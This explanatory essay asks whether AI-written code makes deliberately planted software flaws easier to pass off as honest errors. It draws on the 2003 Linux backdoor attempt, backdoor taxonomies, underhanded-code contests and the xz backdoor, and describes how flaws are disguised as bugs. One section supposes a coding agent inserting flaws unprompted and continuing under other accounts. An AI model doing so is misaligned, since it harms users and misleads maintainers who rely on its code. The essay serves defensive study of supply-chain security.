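# AI authorship as plausible deniability for deliberate sabotage in software supply chains

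## How software reaches its users and why the intent behind a flaw matters

A software supply chain consists of a program's code, the people who write and approve it, the systems that build it and the registries that distribute it to users. Anyone involved in that chain can deliberately add a security flaw and make it look like a mistake. AI tools write a large share of new code and get some of it wrong, so a person who planted a flaw can also claim that the AI wrote it.

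### From author to user

Most software projects keep their source code in a repository, a shared store with a history of every change. A programmer works on a separate copy and saves the result as a commit, a recorded change with an author name and a date. The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the project. According to *About pull requests*, a guide from GitHub, the best-known code-hosting site, reviewers comment on the changed lines, automated checks test and scan the code, the author revises, and the change goes into the main branch once the required reviews and checks are complete. In an open-source project, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has the authority to accept the change and decides when to release a new version.

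Users seldom run source code as the programmer wrote it. A build system turns it into a package, usually pulling in other people's packages. The maintainer publishes the package in a registry (npm is the main one for JavaScript), which matches each package name to a file. The user's machine requests the package by name and installs whatever file the registry returns, and few people read any code between publication and installation.

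Attackers have broken in at several points along this route. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for securing the chain, lists known cases by stage. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. Intruders broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and added two malicious commits. At SolarWinds, attackers compromised the build system so that it put malicious code into every build. A commit that diverts money to its author is clearly deliberate, but intent is harder to judge when a malicious change looks like a bug.

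### Two lines in the Linux kernel

In 2003 the Linux kernel developers kept their master copy in a commercial system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked it, so BitKeeper's maker, BitMover, maintained a second copy in an older system called CVS. That copy was updated automatically, and no one was supposed to edit it by hand. On 5 November, Larry McVoy of BitMover reported in *BK2CVS problem* (2003), a message to the kernel mailing list, that someone had, but said it was "not a big deal". Three entries in one file's log lacked the pointer that linked each genuine change to its record in BitKeeper. One had the comment "Oops, I worked on the the wrong file, fixed again." All three carried the name of David Miller, a kernel developer, who denied making them.

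Another developer asked to see the changed lines. The two lines looked like a routine check that would return an error if a program made a certain call with an unusual pair of options and the user's ID number was zero. But the author had typed one equals sign, which assigns a value in C, instead of two, which compare values. The line therefore set the user's ID to zero instead of checking whether it was zero. Zero is the ID of root, the administrator who can do anything on the machine, so any program that made the call with those options would have taken control. Within half an hour of seeing the lines, Chad Kitching wrote that they looked like an attempt to backdoor the kernel, and McVoy replied that he had missed it.

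The flaw could have been a typing slip, since programmers often confuse the two operators. One developer on the list pointed to a pair of parentheses that kept the compiler from warning about the assignment. Years later, readers argued the point again in the comments on *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, an account from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. One of them countered that C's rules require the parentheses in that position, and that many programmers add them out of habit anyway. The check's logic is better evidence against a slip. With the right operator, it would have forbidden only the administrator from using a harmless combination of options, which serves no evident purpose. This does not rule out one reader's suggestion that a tired developer with direct access cut corners at four in the morning.

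The way the change arrived is much harder to explain as an innocent mistake. It had no approval record and did not exist in the master copy. It was on a server that someone had apparently broken into, and it carried the name of a man who said it was not his. BitMover found it because a nightly job compared checksums, short numbers computed from file contents, between its in-house copy and the public one. That comparison would have flagged any stray edit, harmless or not, so people had to work out what this one was for.

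Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, said on the list that the change could not have reached an official release. Theodore Ts'o, another senior developer, was a little less sure about distributions that might have built from the CVS copy. McVoy added that developers using that copy could have unknowingly submitted the two lines in their own patches. The history would then have named an innocent person as the author, and the evidence of the break-in might never have been found. Investigators would have had to judge intent from a wrong operator and parentheses whose purpose was debatable.

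No one has identified the culprit, and Princeton CITP doubts that anyone will without a confession or an incriminating document. The public record is still clear about the purpose of the change. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*, an entry from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes it as a backdoor that never reached a release.

### What the terms mean

A backdoor is a feature that someone deliberately puts in a system, without its users' knowledge, to give a person access they should not have. Intent is part of the definition. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) requires an intentional construct that its implementer knows about and the end user does not. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes that a mechanism is a backdoor only if it meets all three tests of intent, consent and access.

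A bugdoor is a backdoor in the form of an ordinary-looking exploitable bug. The 2003 change is an early, well-documented example. The wider term "planted flaw" covers any security defect that someone inserted on purpose. An honest error is a security defect that nobody intended, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Identical code can be either a planted flaw or an honest error, depending on whether someone intended the defect.

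A suspect has plausible deniability when the available evidence cannot rule out an innocent explanation, even if nobody believes it. That deniability ends once new evidence, such as a recovered message or a server log, rules the explanation out. Thomas and Francillon, who also define deniability formally, suggest looking for intent in the version-control history of open-source software, which is where the innocent explanation failed in the 2003 case.

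In *Defending Against Crypto Backdoors* (2013), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that a competent saboteur designs a backdoor to look like a mistake if it is found. He judged the Linux change probably deliberate and a notorious flaw in Debian's random number generator probably accidental. He also doubted that a key in Microsoft's software with "NSA" in its name was a backdoor, because a real one would not be so obvious. This reasoning is sensible but a little alarming, because it lets a subtle flaw pass as a bug and a blatant one as too clumsy for a professional, which makes a flaw's appearance weak evidence of intent.

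### Sorting flaws by origin

Security researchers were trying to separate accident from malice well before the Linux episode. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) documented 50 real flaws and classified each by how it entered the system, when it entered, and which part of the system it was in. They divided flaws into inadvertent and intentional, and divided the intentional ones into malicious and non-malicious. Malicious flaws include Trojan horses (programs that pose as something useful), trapdoors and time bombs. Non-malicious intentional flaws are features that somebody added deliberately but without wishing harm, such as a remote debugging facility that also lets an intruder in. They classified 32 of the 50 flaws as inadvertent, 10 as malicious and 8 as intentional but not malicious.

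Landwehr and colleagues write that "characterizing intention is tricky". They grant that a malicious flaw could be disguised as an inadvertent one, but expect analysts to be able to tell the two apart in practice, since nobody creates a Trojan horse by accident. That is true of Trojan horses, but their own cases do not test it for anything subtler. Nine of the ten malicious flaws, most of them viruses, entered systems already in operation, and the tenth was in compiled code. The collection has no malicious flaw in source code that a reviewer might have taken for a bug. The researchers warned that their sample was not representative, and they are less hopeful elsewhere in the paper, where they write that a programmer who knows how the review works "may well be able to disguise the flaws he introduces".

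Part of the taxonomy later entered the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE (2006), which runs the catalogue, added an "inadvertent" category with Landwehr's name on the submission. It has since retired both that category and its intentional counterpart because they brought "unnecessary complexity" to the catalogue's structure. The reason was organisational, but the decision fits most security work, in which analysts record what is wrong with the code and leave open whether anyone intended it.

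### What hangs on the answer

A flaw has to be fixed whether or not it was deliberate. Finite State, a firm that sells analysis of device software, goes further in its post *Vulnerability or Backdoor?* and argues that users should hardly care about intent. The firm had found at least one potential backdoor in 55% of the Huawei firmware images it examined, and people kept asking whether these were deliberate. It replied that technical analysis alone can almost never establish intent, and that a criminal who stumbles on a hole can use it as easily as the spy who planted it.

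That advice is sound for someone deciding what to patch but poor for the project that let the flaw in. After an honest error, maintainers fix the code and perhaps add a test. After a planted flaw, they have to assume that the person will try again, or already has. They must decide whether to remove the contributor and whether to re-examine everything else that person submitted, as happened in 2024 after a maintainer planted the xz backdoor in a widely used compression library. Other projects that took code from that contributor need a warning, and prosecutors may need the evidence. Landwehr and colleagues saw that intent also affects how to spend a security budget. They favored more review and testing if most flaws are accidents, and more trustworthy hires and more penetration testing if the significant ones are malicious.

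A project that treats every bug as sabotage will drive off volunteers over typing slips, and it may blame the wrong person, as anyone who trusted the author field in 2003 would have blamed Miller. But if the project accepts every excuse, a saboteur will still be able to commit code. The saboteur can keep that access without being believed, as long as the project doubts that the flaw was deliberate.

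### Three things "the AI wrote it" can mean

A contributor who says that the AI wrote a flaw may be describing any of three events.

A person who says an AI wrote the flawed code may have asked the AI for the flaw. In that case the statement is true but doesn't excuse the person, because they planted the flaw deliberately.

Or the person asked for something ordinary, the tool got it wrong, and the person passed the result on without reading it. This is an honest error. The carelessness may deserve consequences, but not the same ones as sabotage.

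The remaining possibility is that a coding agent introduced the flaw without any person telling it to. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and submits code over many steps with little supervision. Removing the contributor then achieves little if the same agent keeps working under other accounts, and investigators have to examine the model, whoever trained or configured it, and the text it read while working.

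An investigator who has only the commit may be unable to tell these cases apart. They differ in things outside the code: what the person typed, what the tool returned, whether anyone read it and what the person did afterwards. The usual records start too late to capture this. SLSA's *Terminology* defines source code as material that persons directly authored or reviewed, and provenance, the record of where software came from, is traced back only to that point, which leaves out any earlier conversation with a coding tool. Code that an agent commits without any human having read it does not fit the definition.

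Blaming an AI tool would not have helped whoever altered the Linux copy in 2003. An AI error could explain the wrong operator, but not an unapproved entry made on a compromised server under another man's name. The excuse is more useful to someone who opens an ordinary pull request under their own account and waits for a maintainer to merge it. Since the code arrives by a normal route, any dispute about intent has to be settled from the code and whatever else the contributor left behind. Does the spread of AI-written code make such a planted flaw harder to tell from an honest error, and if so, what evidence could still distinguish them?

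## Bugdoor research and underhanded-code contests

Most work on flaws disguised as mistakes dates from before AI tools wrote much code. Researchers tried to define when a backdoor is deniable, and programmers competed to write malicious code that would still pass for an honest error if someone found it. Both groups assumed that a person had written the code.

### The parts of a backdoor

Thomas and Francillon wanted a definition exact enough to build detection tools on, because analysts were still finding most real backdoors by slow manual work. They divide every backdoor into four parts, all of which it needs to work. The input source is where the attacker's data comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is the condition that the data must meet. The payload then moves the program into the privileged state, in which the attacker has access they should not have.

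In one of their real cases, a video recorder from RaySharp, all four are easy to see. The input source is the network connection to the recorder's web page. The trigger is a comparison with a username and password fixed in the code, and the payload is a single step that skips the normal login check. The privileged state is an administrator's session.

### Four descriptions of one program

The four parts describe how a backdoor works, but not whether anyone intended it. To assess intent, Thomas and Francillon compare four descriptions of the same system. Each is a finite state machine, θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ), which models a program as a set of states and the moves between them. S is the set of states, i is the starting state, F is the set of final states, Σ is the set of conditions that can cause a move, and δ gives the next state for each state and condition.

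The developer's machine is the system as its developer conceived it, and the actual machine is the program that exists. The expected machine is what the user believes the program does, and the reverse-engineered machine is what an analyst reconstructs by studying it. A backdoor is at least partly present in the developer's machine and the actual machine, but absent from the expected machine. An analyst has detected it once the reconstruction includes the trigger, the payload and a route between them. To call it a backdoor, the analyst must also show that the developer's machine contained it.

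Nobody can inspect the developer's machine, so Thomas and Francillon infer its contents from the route between trigger and payload. They count a route as intentional if it is explicit, meaning that the analyst can find it in the code. A non-explicit route appears only when an attacker's input makes the program misbehave, for example by overflowing the space set aside for it, and could be the result of an ordinary bug. This distinction leads to the following definitions.

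| Verdict | Developer's machine | Actual program | User's expectation | Analyst's reconstruction, once found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Deniable backdoor | Cannot tell | Present | Absent | Present |
| Accidental vulnerability | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
| Normal privileged access | Present | Present | Present | Present |

Thomas and Francillon applied the scheme to eleven real backdoors in routers, cameras, video recorders and a network storage device. All eleven had explicit routes, and they concluded that none was deniable and that the implementers should be held accountable. The only backdoor they judged deniable was a twelfth, which other researchers had built into the web server Nginx as a demonstration. Its trigger was a bug, although they thought the payload looked intentional to anyone who found it.

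### How far the verdicts can be trusted

Thomas and Francillon's rule that an explicit route proves intent works well for a secret password, which somebody had to choose and type, but badly for errors of logic. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) describes a bug in Apple's software in which one repeated line skipped the check of a server's signature, letting anyone impersonate the server. Schneier and colleagues had no reason to think that anyone had inserted it maliciously. Yet the route is explicit in the code, so on a strict reading the rule would make the bug an intentional backdoor. The 2003 Linux change is also hard to classify under the rule, because Thomas and Francillon discuss it among the bug-based cases even though its wrong operator also created an ordinary path through the code.

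A route that somebody wrote on purpose need not be malicious. Thomas and Francillon acknowledge that manufacturers often describe such features as leftover debugging tools or a way to update settings. One of the eleven, a Western Digital storage device, accepted a value in an unencrypted browser cookie as proof that the user was an administrator. A spy might have arranged that, but so might a developer who knew little about security. The company can fairly be held responsible either way, so the verdict on accountability is better supported than the word "intentional".

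The boundary between a deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability is even harder to draw. Thomas and Francillon say the two are technically indistinguishable. Their definitions separate them by whether someone can argue for intent on non-technical grounds. A planted flaw that left no such grounds would therefore be classified as accidental for lack of evidence, even though someone planted it deliberately.

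Besides checking version history, they suggest that an analyst compare releases of closed software and ask whether the change had a legitimate reason. Code that only raises a user's privileges and is never reached in normal use also points to intent, as does a deliberate check that controls access to a bug. They concede that these methods depend on human intuition and give no concrete proof. Their example of a history that identifies the author is the 2003 Linux change, but the name in its log is disputed.

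Thomas and Francillon think intent is often a social or political matter, and their model leaves that side of it out. This is reasonable in a paper about program structure, but that side is the hardest part of a real accusation.

### The developer's view when a model writes the code

Thomas and Francillon did not consider code that one party requests and an AI model writes. Their scheme needs a developer with a view of the system, and it is unclear who the developer of such code is.

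A contributor might ask a coding tool for a login page and submit the result unread. The contributor's view of the program then contains little more than a login page, which is about what a user expects of it. The model supplied the details, and investigators have no established way to reconstruct a developer's machine for a model. If the page has a flaw that nobody requested, it would count as an accident under the scheme, mainly because the contributor's view is almost empty.

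A contributor who asked an AI tool for the flaw intended it from the start, even without writing any of the code. The scheme gives the right answer in that case if someone kept the prompt. It is less useful when a contributor asked for something ordinary, noticed the tool's mistake and submitted it anyway, because the prompt would look innocent even though the contributor knew about the flaw.

AI authorship most weakens the rule about explicit routes. In 2018 it was fair to assume that a person had put a fixed password into a program. Now a model could write one as a placeholder and a hurried contributor could pass it on, so even a backdoor as crude as the one found in RaySharp's recorder could have an innocent explanation. That explanation is less plausible than it would be for a subtle bug. A maintainer can ask how the contributor missed something so visible, and logs may show whether anyone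 who should not have known the password used it.

### Harm without a saboteur

Schneier and colleagues rate weaknesses from the saboteur's perspective on ten properties, in three groups. Secrecy covers how hard the weakness is to detect, how few people have to know about it, and how plausibly someone could deny it. Utility covers how easy it is to use, how severe the damage is, how long it survives discovery, and whether the saboteur can see others exploiting it. Scope covers the number of victims, how precisely the saboteur can target them, and how well the saboteur can control who else can use it.

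The paper defines plausible deniability as the extent to which people who discover a weakness could consider it benign or unintentional. Deniability is therefore a matter of degree, and it is separate from how hard the weakness is to find. The ratings of low, medium and high are the researchers' own judgments, which they call subjective.

Their clearest case of high deniability was an accident. In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a version of Linux, disabled two lines in its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because a debugging tool had flagged them for handling memory in an unusual way. Those lines also supplied most of the randomness for the library's secret keys. Without them, an affected system could generate only 32,767 different key pairs, so an attacker could compute them all in advance and then impersonate servers, log in to machines or decrypt traffic. Although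 the source code was public, the flaw lasted from September 2006 to May 2008.

Schneier and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that the change was an honest mistake. They still call the developer the "saboteur", explaining that the word describes a role and not an intent. The label is unfortunate for someone who was trying to silence a warning, but someone acting deliberately could have made the same change alone and given exactly the same explanation.

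The table shows some of their ratings for five cases. Dual EC was a standard random number generator whose built-in constants could let whoever chose them, allegedly the US National Security Agency (NSA), predict its output. The export version of Lotus Notes, an office program, openly gave the NSA part of each encryption key. Heartbleed was an OpenSSL bug that let attackers read a server's memory.

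| Weakness | Probable origin | Plausible deniability | Control over who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus Notes | Deliberate and documented | Low | High |
| Dual EC | Allegedly deliberate | Low | High |
| Debian's OpenSSL | Honest error | High | Low |
| Heartbleed | Honest error | High | Low |
| Apple's repeated line | Honest error | High | Low |

Across the five cases, the weaknesses that gave a saboteur more control were harder to deny. Exclusive access generally requires a secret that only the saboteur holds, and such a secret is hard to explain as an accident. Schneier and colleagues make that point about Dual EC, and observe that none of the weaknesses was best on every measure. However, five cases are very few, and the three deniable ones are all thought to be accidents, so they show what a good bugdoor could look like but not that anyone has built one. A successful bugdoor might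 be among them, recorded as an honest error.

### Why an attacker might prefer a backdoor

The security researcher Dave Aitel made an argument centred on the same trade-off in a mailing list post on 1 April 2024, just after the xz backdoor became public. In *Bugdoor vs Backdoor*, Aitel (2024) wrote that many people, including technical experts, did not see why anyone would bother with a backdoor when they could add a lot of bugdoors.

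He thought bugdoors were easy to introduce. An attacker can join the team of a large project and contribute code that mishandles some input or gets authentication slightly wrong, and every serious hacking group he knew of had experimented with the idea. But other hackers can find the bug, as can fuzzers (tools that feed a program large amounts of unusual input), and anyone with the skill can then exploit it. Using the bug is also risky. Attacks that corrupt a program's memory are never fully reliable and can fail at the worst moment, and the traffic needed to prepare the target may look abnormal.

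A bugdoor never meets the standard that intelligence agencies call NOBUS ("nobody but us"). A backdoor locked with a cryptographic key can come close. The xz backdoor used such a key, which kept other attackers out but, once discovered, could not be mistaken for a programming error.

Aitel argues from experience and gives no figures for how often anyone plants bugs. He is also writing about attackers who care who else gets in. A government that wants to spy without exposing its own citizens to criminals has a reason to build a backdoor that only it can use. A thief who needs access for one weekend may not mind if others can use the same bug, and a saboteur who only wants to damage a project may welcome it. For these two, a credible claim that the bug was an accident is worth the loss of control. Aitel's warning about reliability applies mainly to memory corruption. Slightly wrong authentication,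 which he also mentions, can work every time.

### The Underhanded C Contest

Hobbyists have published dozens of planted bugs, which agencies and criminals have reasons to keep secret. Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University in New York, started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005. It ran until 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015, according to *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a survey from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre. The contest's *FAQ* credits the idea to Daniel Horn's Obfuscated V contest of 2004, which asked for a simple program that would miscount votes on election day. Craver was impressed that a short program could fail on a single date and work correctly during testing.

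Each year's task combined an ordinary job with a hidden harm. In 2013, entrants had to measure how closely two members of a social network were connected while giving themselves access to strangers' accounts. In 2014, they wrote code that carried out a secret surveillance order but also leaked the fact of the surveillance. In 2015, they had to compare radiation readings from a nuclear warhead with a reference sample while letting a fake pass.

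An entry's source code had to look clear and innocent to another programmer. The scoring rules in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (Craver, 2014) gave more points to short, readable entries, on the grounds that hiding a bug in them is more impressive. Tricks that relied on the reader's eyesight counted as much as tricks that relied on obscure language features. Entries earned more if they still looked innocent with syntax highlighting. Humor and spite also earned extra points, such as for evil behavior in an error-checking routine.

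The most relevant rule gave more points to a bug that, once discovered, the author could plausibly pass off as an innocent programming error. Craver added that this was crucial in 2014 because a programmer who leaked the surveillance on purpose would be in serious trouble. Once someone understands a well-hidden flaw, its author's only protection is the excuse that it was a mistake. In *Faking Fissile Material*, which presents his winning 2015 entry, Åkesson likewise describes the contest as one for covert behavior that the author can explain away as a bug.

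### What the judges rewarded and what gave entries away

The 2013 Underhanded C Contest drew over 40 entries. In *The 2013 Challenge*, the judges wrote that many runners-up were just as deniable as the winning program, so its brevity, at 54 lines, helped decide the result. They also gave an honorable mention to an entry they enjoyed but considered too visible. It contained a line that was "obviously intentional" once caught.

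The judges were stricter about realism in 2015, when they again had over 40 entries. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reported that about a third used the same kind of arithmetic oversight, and that most of those missed the shortlist. Some left out a check that any careful C programmer would look for, which the judges thought too brazen. Others worked only in circumstances too contrived to arise in an inspection. Craver called one elaborate entry "ultimately suspicious, but fun". He was uneasy about another because it copied the readings into a complicated structure when a simple loop would have worked.

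The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, the sponsor's announcement of the 2015 result, lists brevity, readability and plausible deniability among the reasons for Åkesson's win. It also notes that no standards existed for writing or reviewing code used to verify arms control treaties. An inspector who found such a bug would have had no agreed practice to judge it against.

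The judges usually became suspicious of code around the flaw that had no good reason to be there. The 2003 Linux change also drew suspicion partly because it had no evident purpose. Short code gives a saboteur less to explain. But pointless code is weaker evidence of sabotage when honest contributors also write a lot of it. If a coding tool tends to add needless structures or odd checks, they reveal less about the person who submitted them.

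### Planted flaws built from common mistakes

In 2020, Wheeler examined the published programs from the 2004 vote-counting contest, which he had entered. Many of the tricks were mistakes that programmers already make, such as writing past the end of a memory area or confusing similar characters. Five kinds of problem accounted for 25 of the 40 programs he analyzed.

Wheeler then found that 30 of the 40 programs would have been caught by five simple checks, including compiler warnings, a tool that detects memory errors and limits on some easily misused features of C. Another was missed only because of an apparent defect in the compiler's warnings. He judged that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a human reader, which left three undetected. The result is encouraging, but Wheeler had looked at the programs before choosing the checks, and he estimated the memory tool's results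 without running it on every program.

These checks work because the contestants closely imitated honest errors. For the same reason, a warning cannot show whether an error was deliberate. A compiler that warns about a wrong operator does so whether it was sabotage or a tired volunteer's mistake.

Wheeler also found the malicious lines hard to locate, even when he knew that a program was malicious and had a hint about the method. In four cases the organizers' published explanation was wrong, misleading or did not match the code, even though they knew that every entrant was trying to cheat. One of those four programs contained no attack, and he dropped it from the analysis. He got better at finding the malicious lines with practice, and suggested training reviewers on such samples.

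### Successors in cryptography and smart contracts

Adam Caudill and Taylor Hornby started the Underhanded Crypto Contest in 2014. It was inspired by the C contest and sought systems that look secure to experts but have a subtle weakness, according to the rules quoted in *Underhanded Crypto* (ianG, 2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list. When the first winners were announced in March 2015, Caudill reported in *on the underhanded crypto contest* (2015) that some people had found the entries a bit scary. He hoped they would serve as training material and lead to fewer backdoors, "intentional or otherwise".

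The contest ran until 2018. Wheeler noticed that many of its winners relied on highly technical weaknesses in the cryptography rather than common coding mistakes, and he concluded that specialists have to review such code in depth. Expertise also affects deniability, because an ordinary programmer can plausibly claim not to know a fine point of cryptography, as the Debian developer could have done, while an expert who makes the same change would find that harder.

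Solidity is a programming language for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Its underhanded contest took place in 2017, 2020 and 2022. Entrants in 2022 had to write a currency exchange that looked fair but could be manipulated (Solidity, 2022). The organizers warned that using low-level code for no clear reason would immediately look suspicious, however clever the flaw. Entries were anonymous, and entrants explained the flaw in a separate file so that judges could read the code first. Wheeler records that Solidity's developers used the 2017 results to improve the language and its compiler.

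### What a contest cannot show

The judges in these contests know that every entry contains a planted flaw. Even Solidity's judges, who could read the code before the explanation, knew there was something to find. But most of the bugs a maintainer finds in pull requests were never planted. When a contest judge calls a bug plausibly deniable, the judge is predicting what such a maintainer would believe. Testing that prediction would require mixing the entries with programs that contain honest errors and asking readers to sort them. None of the published rules called for that, so the contests show that people can write convincing fakes but don't measure how often reviewers mistake them for accidents.

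The published samples may also make underhanded code look easier to write than it is, because they are mainly the best entries. Craver's site discusses winners, runners-up and a few others, and Wheeler had asked for the full set but had not received it by the time he wrote. Entrants could also design a small program around its flaw. Someone attacking an established project usually has to fit the flaw into other people's code, answer their questions without exposing it, and keep it working as they change the code.

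Contest judges based their idea of an innocent mistake on human programmers. In the last underhanded C contest, which closed in 2015, they called an entry contrived if no sensible programmer would write it that way. A contributor whose code looks contrived can now say that an AI tool wrote it. The contest verdicts can't be used to estimate how often that would be true, because it depends on the mistakes that coding tools make.

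Contestants also had no history for anyone to investigate. They submitted a file, usually with an explanation of the trick, and the judges scored the code. A contributor to a real project leaves a record of past account activity, messages with the maintainers, and behavior after the change is merged. An excuse that would satisfy a contest judge may not convince someone who checks that record.

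## The xz backdoor and how its intent was established

XZ Utils is compression software that most Linux distributions include. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and largely alone. A contributor using the name Jia Tan left almost two and a half years of public records in the project before anyone became suspicious. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, announced that the two latest releases contained a backdoor. Other developers then reread everything Tan had submitted, including changes that had looked harmless at first.

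### From first patch to release manager

Tan sent a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) by the programmer Russ Cox. The next few patches also look harmless in hindsight. In November Tan submitted a change to some error-reporting code in libarchive, a separate library for reading archive files, and its maintainers accepted it.

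The pressure on Collin began in April 2022, when an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's patches had stalled, although Collin had already merged four others. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologized for being slow and said that Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

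By the end of the year Tan could commit directly to the repository. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's commits, GitHub activity and mailing list, and found that Tan mainly wrote code in 2022 and did most of the maintenance in 2023, including the translations and the build system. Tan also took over making the release archives, the packaged files that Linux distributions download and build, and had Google's automated bug-finding service send its reports to Tan's address.

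In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen submitted two patches that let the library pick the fastest version of a routine when a program starts. Collin reworked part of the code, and the project adopted the feature, which the backdoor later depended on.

The attack lasted five weeks. On 23 February 2024 Tan added the malicious code to the repository, disguised as test data, and the next day released version 5.6.0. In early March people testing Red Hat's distributions began to see memory errors. Tan replaced the test files on 9 March and released version 5.6.1, which stopped the errors. Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian to adopt the new version, and Debian did so two days later. On 28 March Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same. Freund privately warned Debian and other distributions that day.

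### How Freund reasoned

Remote logins on Freund's Debian test systems had been using too much processor time, and a memory-checking tool had reported errors. Freund (2024) wrote in his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of the package, but then found that the project's own release archives contained a script missing from its public repository. When a distribution built the package, the script extracted code from the supposed test data and put it into the library. On systems where the login server OpenSSH loaded that library indirectly, the code took over part of the login check. An attacker with the right private key could then run commands without logging in.

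Because the activity had gone on for weeks, Freund reasoned that either the committer was directly involved or someone had severely compromised the committer's system. He thought a compromise less likely because the committer had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists.

That detail matters because the memory errors came from a bug in the backdoor. Jones (2024), who works on Fedora at Red Hat, recalled in a message to Fedora's developers that Fedora had reported the errors to Tan and that version 5.6.1 then included a fix. An intruder using Tan's account would have had to handle these reports and repair the backdoor in Tan's name without the real Tan objecting. Someone with full control of Tan's computer and email could have done this, so Freund was right to call this explanation less likely rather than impossible.

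Other developers were also careful not to overstate what they knew. In another message, Jones (2024) called the backdoor "intentional for sure" but said nobody yet knew whether this was an account takeover or a "long con". The code's concealment showed that someone had built the backdoor deliberately, but not whether it was the person who had been helping Collin since 2021.

The older accounts made it harder to believe that someone had taken over Tan's account. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches, and thinks the accounts were probably fake. The theft of Tan's account in 2024 would not explain why such accounts had campaigned for a new maintainer in 2022, or why Jansen, who had supplied the groundwork in 2023, came back to promote the compromised release. This evidence is circumstantial,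 but if Tan was innocent, each of these accounts would need a separate explanation.

### Sorting the acts

Most of what Tan and the supporting accounts did in public had an ordinary explanation. The table lists their main acts, with how each might have looked to a maintainer in isolation and how it looked after 29 March 2024.

| Act | Innocent explanation, taken alone | Reading once the whole was known |
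|---|---|---|
| Less safe error reporting in libarchive, 2021 | Careless choice of function | Suspicious, but with no proven link to xz |
| Calls for a new maintainer, 2022 | Impatient users | Probably fake accounts working for Tan |
| Choosing routines at startup, 2023 | Small gain in speed | Necessary for the backdoor, though perhaps genuine |
| Turning that feature off in Google's tests, 2023 | Conflict with a testing tool | Possible groundwork |
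| Error that disabled a sandbox check, 2024 | Typing slip | Sabotage, according to Collin |
| Urging distributions to upgrade, 2024 | Keen maintainer | An effort to spread the backdoor |
| Attack code posing as test data, 2024 | None once decoded | Deliberate |
| Altered script found only in the release archives, 2024 | None once decoded | Deliberate |
| Replacement test files with a false explanation, 2024 | None once decoded | Repair of the backdoor |

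The sandbox check is the part of the case closest to a bugdoor. The xz command can use Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do, and a test during the build checks whether the system supports it. In late February 2024 Tan submitted a correction to that test, which the project had discussed beforehand. The correction contained a small typo that made the test fail every time, so the affected builds left the sandbox out. The log lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the error. On 30 March Collin repaired what he now called a "sabotaged" check. Velvindron (2024), replying in the thread with Freund's warning, traced the faulty line to a change by Tan dated 26 February.

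Collin had good reasons to call the error sabotage. It switched off Landlock, which protects the xz command, and it came from Tan, who had added the malicious code three days earlier. But Cox could not say what the error was for, because the login attack used the library, not the command. Tan also made many mistakes that Collin considers innocent. In a commit-by-commit review on the project's website, Tukaani, Collin lists a copy-and-paste error, a broken compiler check and a regression that survived from January to November 2023. The Landlock error could have been another honest mistake. Sabotage is still more likely, mainly because of who made the change and when.

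Even less evidence connects the libarchive change to an attack. Tan had replaced a function that removes control characters from error messages with one that leaves them in. No one noticed at the time, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024). The day after Freund's warning, Ormandy (2024) wrote in the same thread that the change seemed "pretty minor" but a bit suspicious now that people knew what its author had been doing. Maste (2024), in *tar*, had already restored the safer function in a patch whose title was about making error reporting more robust. The GNU Guix distribution then kept the same patch under a file name that called the original change a potential backdoor. The code had been public since 2021 and drew suspicion only because of what people had since learned about Tan.

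Przymus and Durieux say it is still unclear whether Jansen's patches were genuine or part of the plan, and Cox says the patches on their own could have been an innocent improvement. The emails urging distributions to upgrade were also ordinary. Jones had sent similar emails about his own software, and he wrote that a keen maintainer is normally welcome.

### When hindsight made innocent acts look guilty

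After 29 March, people read sinister motives into innocent changes. Tan had shortened the project's instructions for reporting security bugs, which many readers took as an attempt to delay disclosure or discourage reports. Collin explained that he had already asked Tan to simplify similar forms, and that shortening these instructions seemed reasonable. Others pointed to a commit with Collin's name and a strange time zone. Tan had put it in Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work.

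The archives for version 5.4.5 had the wrong file permissions. Collin thought Tan had simply used the wrong packaging command, but Tan would not admit it, even though doing so would have been the easiest way to end the questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had made himself and found nothing else wrong. An investigator who knew only about Tan's evasive answers might have treated that release as part of the attack.

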